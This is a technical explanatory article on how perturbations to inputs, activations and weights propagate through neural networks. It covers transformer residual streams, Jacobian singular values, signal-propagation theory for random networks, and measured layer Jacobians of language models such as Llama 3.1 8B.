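# Stability and geometry of internal representations in neural networks under perturbation

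## Activations, layers and what counts as a perturbation

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation, and in a modern language model it usually has several thousand entries. An activation can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, where distances and directions have their ordinary meaning. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, an activation or the network's weights, made to measure the response. Some perturbations die out in later layers, while others grow until they change the output. Researchers study stability to find out which perturbations die out, which grow, and why. The subject began with image classifiers and the theory of untrained networks, but most of the evidence since 2024 comes from language models.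 Much of the interest comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, because its tools mostly read or edit activations.

### A vector updated layer by layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token, the embedding, and every layer then adds something to that vector:

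$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation entering layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Since layers only add to it, the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each token position has its own stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that many of the experiments use, the stream has 4,096 dimensions and passes through 32 layers.

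The function $f_\ell$ has two parts, which act in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the current and earlier positions, converts the scores into weights that sum to one (softmax), and adds a weighted mixture of vectors computed from those positions. A perturbation at one token can therefore spread to later tokens but not to earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The best-known such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

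The equations leave out normalisation. In most current designs, each block first rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the whole residual stream leaves the block's output almost unchanged. Barez and colleagues omit this step because for a fixed input it amounts to little more than multiplication by a constant. A perturbation changes the input, and so changes the constant. If the added vector is large, rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream before the next block processes it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* when they moved activations far along straight lines. At the far ends, the layers just added a fixed vector, so the researchers switched to circular paths, which keep the length of the activation constant.

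After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score (a logit) for each word in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An image classifier takes a fixed grid of pixels and returns one set of probabilities over labels, rather than continuing a sequence of tokens. Many classifiers have no residual stream, so each layer replaces the previous activation. ResNets, the image networks closest in design to transformers, do have one, but they apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself.

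### Three places to perturb

The input is the most realistic place to intervene, since users perturb it whenever they mistype a word. In the three language models that *Latent Undertow* (2026) covers, a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. However, experimenters cannot choose in advance which way a typo will push the activation.

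Perturbing the activation directly solves that problem. The experimenter picks a layer and one or more positions, and adds a vector of chosen length and direction:

$$x = x_{\text{base}} + \alpha d$$

The base activation $x_{\text{base}}$ is the one that the model computed on its own, $d$ is a direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A step's size means little unless it is compared with the distances between real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), which studied the smallest GPT-2 model, used steps from 0 to 101 at layer 6, where two real activations were about 82 apart on average. The longest steps were therefore longer than the typical distance between activations from two unrelated pieces of text.

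Changing the weights is the least selective of the three perturbations. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, deleting some of them or training the model a little further all alter the functions $f_\ell$. The change is present for every input and at every token, and each altered layer adds a new disturbance to any it receives from earlier layers.

Activation patching is a common way to edit an activation by replacing it with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved copy. The remaining layers run as usual. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried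 information about the landmark. Setting the activation to zero would be a much cruder test, because it would also remove any information about the language of the sentence or the need for a place name to follow.

Patching can also use vectors that no prompt produced. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) treats everything after the first layer as a function $F_p(X)$, which maps any vector $X$ inserted at the last position of prompt $p$ to the residual stream after the final layer. If $A$ and $B$ are the activations from two prompts, the experimenter can move $X$ along the line $A + \alpha(B - A)$ and track how the output changes between them.

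### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian $J$ describes how a very small perturbation to one activation changes a later one. It is the matrix of first derivatives of the later activation with respect to the earlier one, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the later activation changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. A small perturbation $\delta$ moves the later activation by approximately $J\delta$. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use the Jacobian of each single layer as a local linear description of what the layer does. For a transformer layer, the Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the derivative of $f_\ell$, so a layer that contributed nothing would pass every perturbation on unchanged. Jacobians can also span many layers; *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace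 in Language Models* uses the derivatives of last-layer activations, at the same token and all later tokens, with respect to an intermediate layer's activation.

A two-dimensional example shows what such a matrix does. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.55 & 1.45 \\ 1.45 & 1.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two perturbations of equal length, $\delta_1 = (0.1,\ 0.1)$ and $\delta_2 = (0.1,\ -0.1)$. Both have length 0.141. Multiplying out, $J\delta_1 = (0.3,\ 0.3)$, which has length 0.424, and $J\delta_2 = (0.01,\ -0.01)$, which has length 0.014. The matrix stretches the first perturbation by a factor of 3 and shrinks the second to a tenth of its size. The two outcomes differ thirtyfold, although nothing about the size of the inputs distinguishes them and the entries of the matrix look unremarkable.

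The factors 3 and 0.1 are the singular values of $J$. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches or shrinks by fixed factors, and any other perturbation is a mixture of them. For instance, the vector $(0.141,\ 0)$ lies halfway between the two directions above, and its image has length 0.30, most of which comes from the stretched component. A Jacobian of the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 singular values. The largest one determines the greatest response that a tiny perturbation of a given length can produce.

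### Where the linear picture fails

The Jacobian describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood of one activation. Patching moves an activation a long way, and over such distances the network bends.

Suppose a position divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 4 higher than the second's. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of 0.982, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the score gap is 0.0177. If the gap falls by 0.1, the linear estimate is a drop in weight of 0.00177, close to the true drop of 0.00185. If the gap instead falls by 8, so that the second token leads by 4, the linear estimate is a drop of 0.14, but the weight actually drops by 0.96, to 0.018. The estimate is too small by a factor of nearly seven because the softmax curve is nearly flat at the starting point. *AtP* (2024) identifies this flatness as a source of false negatives, which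 are components that matter but receive a low estimated effect.

Such estimates are useful because patching every component of a large model one at a time takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching replaces these experiments with a single gradient calculation, which applies the Jacobian idea to one output score. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates correlated only weakly with the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. In other cases, the estimates can be too small.

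Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, work out its form. Let $M(a)$ be an output score as a function of the activation $a$. Then

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the step doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the linear estimate degrades as steps grow. One might hope to predict the error from the component under study alone, say from the curve of a single neuron's nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang found that this fails: the curvature of the whole downstream network exceeded the local curvature by factors of 2 to 66, and the two hardly correlated. Most of the bending happens in the layers that the perturbation has yet to pass through.

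### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Many researchers assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. Barez and colleagues define the word more strictly, requiring a feature both to predict the presence of its concept and to causally affect the model's behaviour. They also allow features with a more complicated shape than a straight line.

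Superposition is the representation of more features than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when each feature is rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The two negative values are interference, and a ReLU removes them, so the readout is exact. If all three features are present equally, their vectors sum to zero and the features can't be recovered. High-dimensional spaces can hold far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The evidence for superposition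 in large language models remains indirect.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding candidate feature directions. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

with many more directions $d_i$ than $x$ has entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients $f_i$, so that most of them are zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Around 65% of the directions in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Whether the rest are the model's own features is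 a harder matter. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE direction is best treated as a candidate.

### Measuring the response

The simplest measure of a response is the L2 (straight-line) distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations at a late layer. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, compares only their directions. It exaggerates differences between small and moderate rotations. Turning a vector by 30 degrees moves its tip about three times as far as turning it by 10 degrees, but the cosine distance rises about ninefold, from 0.015 to 0.134. For this reason, *Latent Undertow* reports angles in degrees.

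The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the output probabilities. With $P$ the original distribution and $Q$ the one after the perturbation,

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Suppose a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, and a perturbation changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. If the perturbation swapped the two probabilities, the divergence would be 1.76 nats. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ in the first case gives 0.044 nats, so their order matters. Two quite different single-layer interventions in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) produced divergences of 0.047 and 0.052 nats, a little more than the shift from 0.9 to 0.8.

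KL divergence is closest to what a user would notice, but it doesn't detect internal changes that don't affect the next-word probabilities. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) relies mainly on L2 distance because plots of KL divergence tend to hide activation plateaus, the regions around real activations where perturbations barely change the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, also measure L2 distance, at the second-to-last layer, and confirm their results with the other two measures.

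The subject has two main questions: how much the network responds to a change of a given size, and whether the response depends on the direction of the change. Under the linear picture, the response would be proportional to the size of the change, and a plateau is one way a network can depart from that. The response does depend on direction to some degree. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that KL responses along the most and least sensitive directions they tried differed by a factor of up to about 70. Researchers still disagree about whether the sensitive directions are the features or just the directions in which activations vary most.

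## How small differences grow or shrink with depth

Each layer multiplies the length of a perturbation by some factor, and these factors compound with depth. A network that lengthens a perturbation by 5% in every layer makes it 11 times as long after 50 layers, and one that shortens it by 5% per layer leaves 8% of its original length. Researchers first worked out what determines this factor in untrained networks, whose weights are random and can be averaged over mathematically. No comparable theory exists for trained networks, and the evidence comes mostly from measurements on image classifiers.

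### The growth factor of a random layer

The theory comes from two papers: Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, set it up, and Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, applied it to training. Both treat fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer computes a weighted sum over all $N$ units of the layer below:

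$$z_i^{\ell+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(z_j^{\ell}) + b_i$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $b_i$ is a constant bias. Before training, each weight is a random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and each bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing by $N$ keeps the sum from growing with the layer's width, so $\sigma_w^2$ (the "weight variance" below) describes the strength of the weights at any width.

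Now add a small perturbation $\delta_j$ to each $z_j$. Subtracting the unperturbed sum removes the bias and leaves

$$\delta_i^{\ell+1} \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)\,\delta_j,$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. Square this and average over the random weights. Products of two different weights average to zero, and each $W_{ij}^2$ averages to $\sigma_w^2/N$, so the mean squared perturbation in the next layer is

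$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}\sum_j \phi'(z_j)^2\,\delta_j^2.$$

If the perturbation points in a random direction, the size of $\delta_j$ has nothing to do with the slope at unit $j$, and the average of the product is the product of the averages. In a wide layer the values $z_j$ follow a Gaussian distribution. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the perturbation by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(z)^2\right].$$

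The length itself changes by $\sqrt{\chi}$. In the terms of the previous section, $\chi$ is the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian.

Larger weights raise $\chi$, and flatter parts of the nonlinear function lower it. Both papers mostly use tanh, an S-shaped function that has slope 1 at zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Large activations fall on its flat parts, so a tanh network needs a weight variance above 1 to reach $\chi = 1$. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the required variance as 1.95 when the bias variance is 0.09.

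### Order, chaos and trainable depth

When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where nearby inputs move closer together with every layer. In a tanh network, any two inputs end up at the same point. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs move apart. Because tanh is bounded, this separation is limited, and the correlation between the inputs settles at a value below 1 that doesn't depend on how similar they were at the start. In the simulations of Poole and colleagues, the correlation took about 20 layers to settle, while the length of each activation vector took about four.

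Whether small differences grow or shrink with depth, a deep network loses the information about which inputs resemble each other. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that this loss is exponential, with a characteristic depth $\xi$. In the ordered phase, $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$, which is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 layers for $\chi = 0.99$. At $\chi = 1$, $\xi$ is infinite.

Gradients create a second difficulty for training. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, and computes gradients by passing derivatives backwards through the same layers. The squared gradient also changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer, so it vanishes before reaching the early layers of an ordered network and explodes in a chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers of 300 units.

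The researchers then trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and weight variances from 1 to 4 on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Networks learned when their depth was below about $6\xi$, with every dataset and training method tested. By that rule, a network with $\chi = 0.9$ can be trained with up to about 57 layers, and one with $\chi = 0.99$ with up to about 600. The factor of six is empirical, and the paper does not explain it. A test with dropout, which switches off random units during training, supports the role of $\xi$. Dropout makes two copies of the same input diverge, so no setting gives an infinite $\xi$, and switching off only 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

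### Absolute and relative differences in ReLU networks

ReLU has slope 0 for negative values and 1 for positive ones. Half of the values in a random layer are negative, so $\mathbb{E}[\phi'^2] = 1/2$ and $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$, which equals 1 when the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ is 2. A variance of 1.8 gives $\chi = 0.9$, and after 50 layers the squared distance between two nearby inputs falls to $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$ of its initial value. A variance of 2.2 gives $\chi = 1.1$, and the squared distance grows by a factor of about 117 over the same depth.

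In a ReLU network without biases, these numbers reflect changes of scale rather than order or chaos. The mean of $\phi(z)^2$ is half the mean of $z^2$, so the squared length of the activation also changes by a factor of $\sigma_w^2/2$ per layer. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1.8$, the activations for two inputs shrink along with the difference between them, and for small differences the ratio stays the same. Multiplying all the weights by a constant rescales every activation but leaves the angles between them unchanged. Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their theory because the length of its activations need not settle at a fixed value.

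Larger relative differences do shrink, at a rate that doesn't depend on the weight variance. For two perpendicular inputs scaled so that each $z$ has variance 1, the mean product of their ReLU outputs is $1/(2\pi)$ and the mean square of each output is $1/2$. The cosine of the angle between the outputs is therefore $1/\pi$, or 0.32, so one layer reduces the angle from 90 degrees to 71. Repeating the calculation gives about 9 degrees after 50 layers. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that correlations in ReLU networks converge to 1 even at a weight variance of 2, though more slowly than in the ordered phase.

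*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) identifies a class of smooth activation functions that let signals travel deeper than ReLU does. In Caesar's simulations, tanh networks at $\chi = 1$ transmitted 1.3 to 4.6 times as many bits about the similarity of two inputs as ReLU networks did.

### From the average direction to the worst one

The factor $\chi$ is an average over directions, and individual directions can differ greatly from it. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the full distribution of singular values for very wide random networks. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers and Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value of the whole Jacobian is about $2eL\,\chi^L$. At $\chi = 1$ and 50 layers this is 272, although the mean is 1, so most of the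 other singular values must be very small. At $\chi = 0.9$ the mean falls to 0.005 but the largest is still 1.4, so the network slightly stretches perturbations in one direction even though it shrinks a random perturbation to a fourteenth of its length.

Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all singular values are close to 1, so the network roughly preserves the size of every small perturbation. Pennington and colleagues showed that networks with S-shaped activation functions can achieve it if the weight matrices are orthogonal (they rotate vectors without distorting them) and the activations stay near the linear part of the function. ReLU networks cannot achieve it with either Gaussian or orthogonal weights. In experiments that included 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10, networks close to isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than the others.

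A common summary of growth along the most sensitive direction is the maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, define as

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\ln s_1(x),$$

where $s_1(x)$ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input $x$ to layer $L$. A positive exponent means that some small perturbation of $x$ grows. The same formula with the growth of one chosen perturbation in place of $s_1$ gives the exponent for that direction. For a random direction in a very wide random network it is $\tfrac12\ln\chi$, or −0.053 per layer at $\chi = 0.9$. Physicists usually define Lyapunov exponents as limits over infinitely many steps. As Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out, transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, so only the finite-time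 version makes sense for them.

### What later work changed in the theory

The original calculations assume infinitely wide layers. In a real layer, the average over units fluctuates, so the layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor, and $\chi$ is only the mean of that factor. Caesar gives the example of layers that multiply the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Averaged over many networks, the squared distance doesn't change, because a few networks have many factors of 1.1. But a typical network has equal numbers of both factors, so its squared distance shrinks by 1% every two layers (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). For the same reason, a tanh network with $N = 64$ units per layer, set exactly to $\chi = 1$, typically shrinks squared distances by a factor of 14 over 100 layers. To compensate, the weight variance has to rise by roughly $8/N$ at a bias variance of 0.05.

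*Optimal Initialization in Depth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for leaky ReLU, a variant that multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. With the standard initial weights, the exponent is negative in narrow networks and rises to zero only at infinite width.

The correction is small in practice. By Caesar's formula, a tanh network with 32 layers of 4,096 units would lose only about 1% of the squared distance. He also trained 96-layer networks with 64 units per layer on MNIST, and even there the correction made no clear difference to accuracy (90.3% against 89.3%, within the error). Networks using a common older rule, with a weight variance of 1, reached only 71.3%.

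Almost every current language model has residual connections, which add each layer's output to the stream. A small perturbation $\delta$ then becomes $\delta + J_f\delta$, where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the added part. If the weights are random with mean zero, the cross term averages to zero, and the squared length is multiplied on average by $1 + \chi_f$, where $\chi_f$ is the factor for the added part alone. An untrained residual network therefore has no ordered phase in which absolute distances shrink. Normalisation limits the growth by rescaling each block's input.

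*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of random weights and derives upper limits on growth that hold for any weights in a bounded set. If a block's output can grow faster than linearly with its input, the upper limit on the activations rises double-exponentially with depth. These limits help designers avoid numerical overflow, but typical perturbations may stay far below them.

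### Noise fades in a trained classifier

Because trained weights are not random, they may affect a real activation and a random perturbation differently. Arora, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), using VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10 to 92% accuracy on held-out images. To the input of one layer, they added Gaussian noise with 10% of the input's length. At every higher layer, they measured the distance between the noisy and clean activations, divided by the length of the clean activation. This relative error fell rapidly over the higher layers, wherever they added the noise.

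The noise becomes smaller relative to the activation because the weight matrix stretches the activation more than the noise. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all input directions, so the matrix stretches it by the root mean square of its singular values. The activation points in one particular direction, which the matrix can stretch by more than that average. Weak weights can't explain the result, since in a ReLU network they would shrink the activation as much as the noise.

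The effect can be large for the matrix from the previous section, whose singular values, 3 and 0.1, have a root mean square of 2.12. Noise of 10% becomes 10% × 2.12/3 = 7% for an activation along the stretched direction, and 10% × 2.12/0.1 = 212% for an activation along the other direction.

Arora and colleagues measure this alignment with the layer cushion. For layer $i$, it is the smallest value that the following ratio takes over the training examples $x$:

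$$\mu_i = \min_{x} \frac{\|A^i a\|}{\|A^i\|_F\,\|a\|}.$$

Here $A^i$ is the weight matrix, $a$ is the activation that it multiplies (after the ReLU of the layer below), and $\|A^i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For a random matrix with $n$ inputs, the ratio is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and relative noise passes through unchanged. A larger cushion means damping. The interlayer cushion $\mu_{i,j}$ extends the idea to several layers. The Jacobian from layer $i$ to layer $j$ takes the place of the weight matrix, and $x^i$, the activation at layer $i$ before its ReLU, takes the place of $a$:

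$$\mu_{i,j} = \min_{x} \frac{\|J^{i,j}x^i\|}{\|J^{i,j}\|_F\,\|x^i\|}.$$

Training greatly increased VGG-19's layer cushion from its value at random initialization, especially from layer 8 upwards. To test whether this increase depends on learning real patterns, Arora and colleagues trained another classifier, AlexNet, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly. The network trained on correct labels had larger cushions and classified 77% of new images correctly, while the other performed at chance.

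### From damping to a bound on errors

The cushions were meant to explain generalisation, the ability to classify new examples correctly. A generalisation bound is a guaranteed upper limit on the error rate for new data. The classical method derives this bound by counting parameters, which is useless for a network with more parameters than training examples. Arora and colleagues instead used the damping to show that a much smaller network would perform nearly as well.

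Their procedure replaces each weight matrix with an approximation that needs only $k$ numbers. It first fixes $k$ random matrices, without looking at the training data, and then records how strongly the weight matrix overlaps with each. The approximation introduces an error into the layer's output that behaves much like Gaussian noise. The layers above damp that noise, so the procedure can tolerate a large error and keep $k$ small. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of parameters needed for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ at the output is proportional to

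$$\frac{c^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_i \frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of layers, $c$ limits how much the ReLUs shrink the activations, and $\mu_{i\to}$ is the smallest interlayer cushion starting at layer $i$. Doubling both cushions of a layer cuts its share sixteenfold. With $m$ training examples, the error on new data is then at most the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly or by too narrow a margin, plus a term that scales with the square root of the parameter count divided by $m$.

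For layer 12 of VGG-19, the formula reduces 2.36 million parameters to about 23,000. For layer 4 it gives 645,000, over four times as many as the layer has. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, and the guarantee applies only to the compressed network, not the original. Even so, the best earlier bound was orders of magnitude worse. Earlier bounds assumed that every layer amplifies an error by its largest singular value, and the comparison shows how pessimistic that is for random noise. A trained network may still amplify errors along a few directions.

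### Sensitivity on and off the training data

Both the Jacobian and the cushions depend on where in the input space they are measured. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared the Jacobian at points near the training data and far from it. They trained 128 ReLU networks, each with 20 layers of 200 units, on MNIST and averaged the results. For each network they followed three ellipses through the space of images: one through three digits of the same class, one through three digits of different classes, and one in a random position. At about a million points along each ellipse, they computed the Jacobian of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels and measured sensitivity as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

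Sensitivity dropped sharply as a path approached a training image and stayed level along the random ellipses. It was also lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes.

Part of the drop may come from the softmax at the end of the network, which is nearly flat when one class has almost all the probability. A network that is confident about its training images will therefore have a small Jacobian near them, even if its logits are as sensitive there as elsewhere. Novak and colleagues avoided this problem with a second measurement. A ReLU network is exactly linear within regions where no unit switches on or off, and they counted how often a path crossed from one region to another. Crossings were also rarer near training images, so the hidden layers behave more simply there.

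They also asked whether less sensitive networks generalise better. Among 2,160 networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, those with a smaller average Jacobian tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Changes known to improve generalisation, such as training on correct rather than random labels, also lowered sensitivity. These are correlations, and they do not hold for some individual images. Certain misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images, as expected when a network is confidently wrong. The study covered only fully connected networks, but *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) found a similar link in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

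Storm and colleagues used the Lyapunov exponent to map where networks are sensitive to small input changes. In narrow tanh networks trained to separate two classes of points in a plane, the exponent was high along a ridge that followed the boundary between the classes. They found the same pattern on MNIST with 16 layers of 20 units, where the exponent was small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and higher between clusters. Along a path that gradually turned a 9 into a 4, it rose near the decision boundary and fell again beyond it. This pattern resembles the activation plateaus of language models, but in the two-class task the ridges faded as the layers got wider.

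Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, and the damping in VGG-19 may not carry over to them either. Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch perturbations more.

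## The Jacobians of trained language models

VGG-19, the network that damped random noise, is an image classifier. For language models, the most complete measurements come from Fernando and Guitchounts, who computed the full Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and took the derivatives at the last token of each passage. Because OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from training, Fernando and Guitchounts also repeated the analysis on that model with random weights (step 0), a third of the way through pretraining (step 471,000) and at its end (step 1.41 million). The comparison separates properties of the architecture, already present at step 0, from those that appear with training.

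The derivatives are exact, but Fernando and Guitchounts passed each activation through its layer alone, as if the text had only one token. A softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, so a perturbation cannot change the attention weights in these Jacobians. With only one token, a perturbation also cannot spread to other positions.

### Amplification with small eigenvalues

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector that stays on the same line. One might expect a matrix whose eigenvalues are all below 1 to shrink everything. Take

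$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix with rows (0.6, 3) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.4, yet it maps the vector (0, 1) to (3, 0.4), which is about three times as long. Under repeated multiplication by this matrix, the vector's length stays above 1 for five steps and falls to 0.64 at the sixth.

This happens because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−15, 1), lie on lines only 4 degrees apart. The vector (0, 1) is the sum of (15, 0) and (−15, 1), two long vectors that almost cancel. The matrix shrinks the first to 60% of its length and the second to 40%, which leaves a horizontal component of 9 − 6 = 3.

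A matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors is normal, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The diagonal matrix with entries 0.6 and 0.4 is normal and shrinks every vector, whereas $A$ is non-normal and has a largest singular value of 3.08. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues behave alike after many applications but can differ greatly over the first few. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, each with a different Jacobian, so the short-term behaviour is the relevant one.

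### Three groups of layers

Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality in two ways. Self-alignment compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 output directions in which the stretched vectors emerge. It is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, as in a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 (64/4,096) if they are unrelated. The Henrici departure,

$$\delta(J) = \frac{\sqrt{\|J\|_F^2 - \sum_i |\lambda_i|^2}}{\|J\|_F},$$

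expresses how much of the matrix's size the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ leave unexplained. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.97 for $A$.

Llama's layers fall into three groups by condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It is about a million in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. The middle layers are also the most contracting: only 17% to 30% of their eigenvalues exceed 1 in size. Self-alignment does not follow this U-shape. It rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47. The other trained models show the same rise in self-alignment, from different starting points:

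| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The Jacobians of untrained OLMo are nearly symmetric at almost every layer, so training did not create the symmetry of the late layers. Training lowered self-alignment at every layer, most of all in the middle layers.

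The late symmetry comes mainly from the residual connection, which adds the identity, a symmetric matrix, to each Jacobian. Without the identity, self-alignment in Llama stays below about 0.20 at every depth. The size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52, so the identity makes up more of the Jacobian in late layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts's term for the early layers, "near-pure rotators", fits only loosely. A rotation is normal and preserves all lengths, but these layers stretch some directions a million times as much as others. Low self-alignment shows only that the directions of the strongest responses are unrelated to the input directions that cause them. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues form complex pairs, each corresponding to a rotation within a plane. But a random Gaussian matrix with $n$ rows has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$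 real eigenvalues on average. For $n = 4{,}096$ that is 51, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

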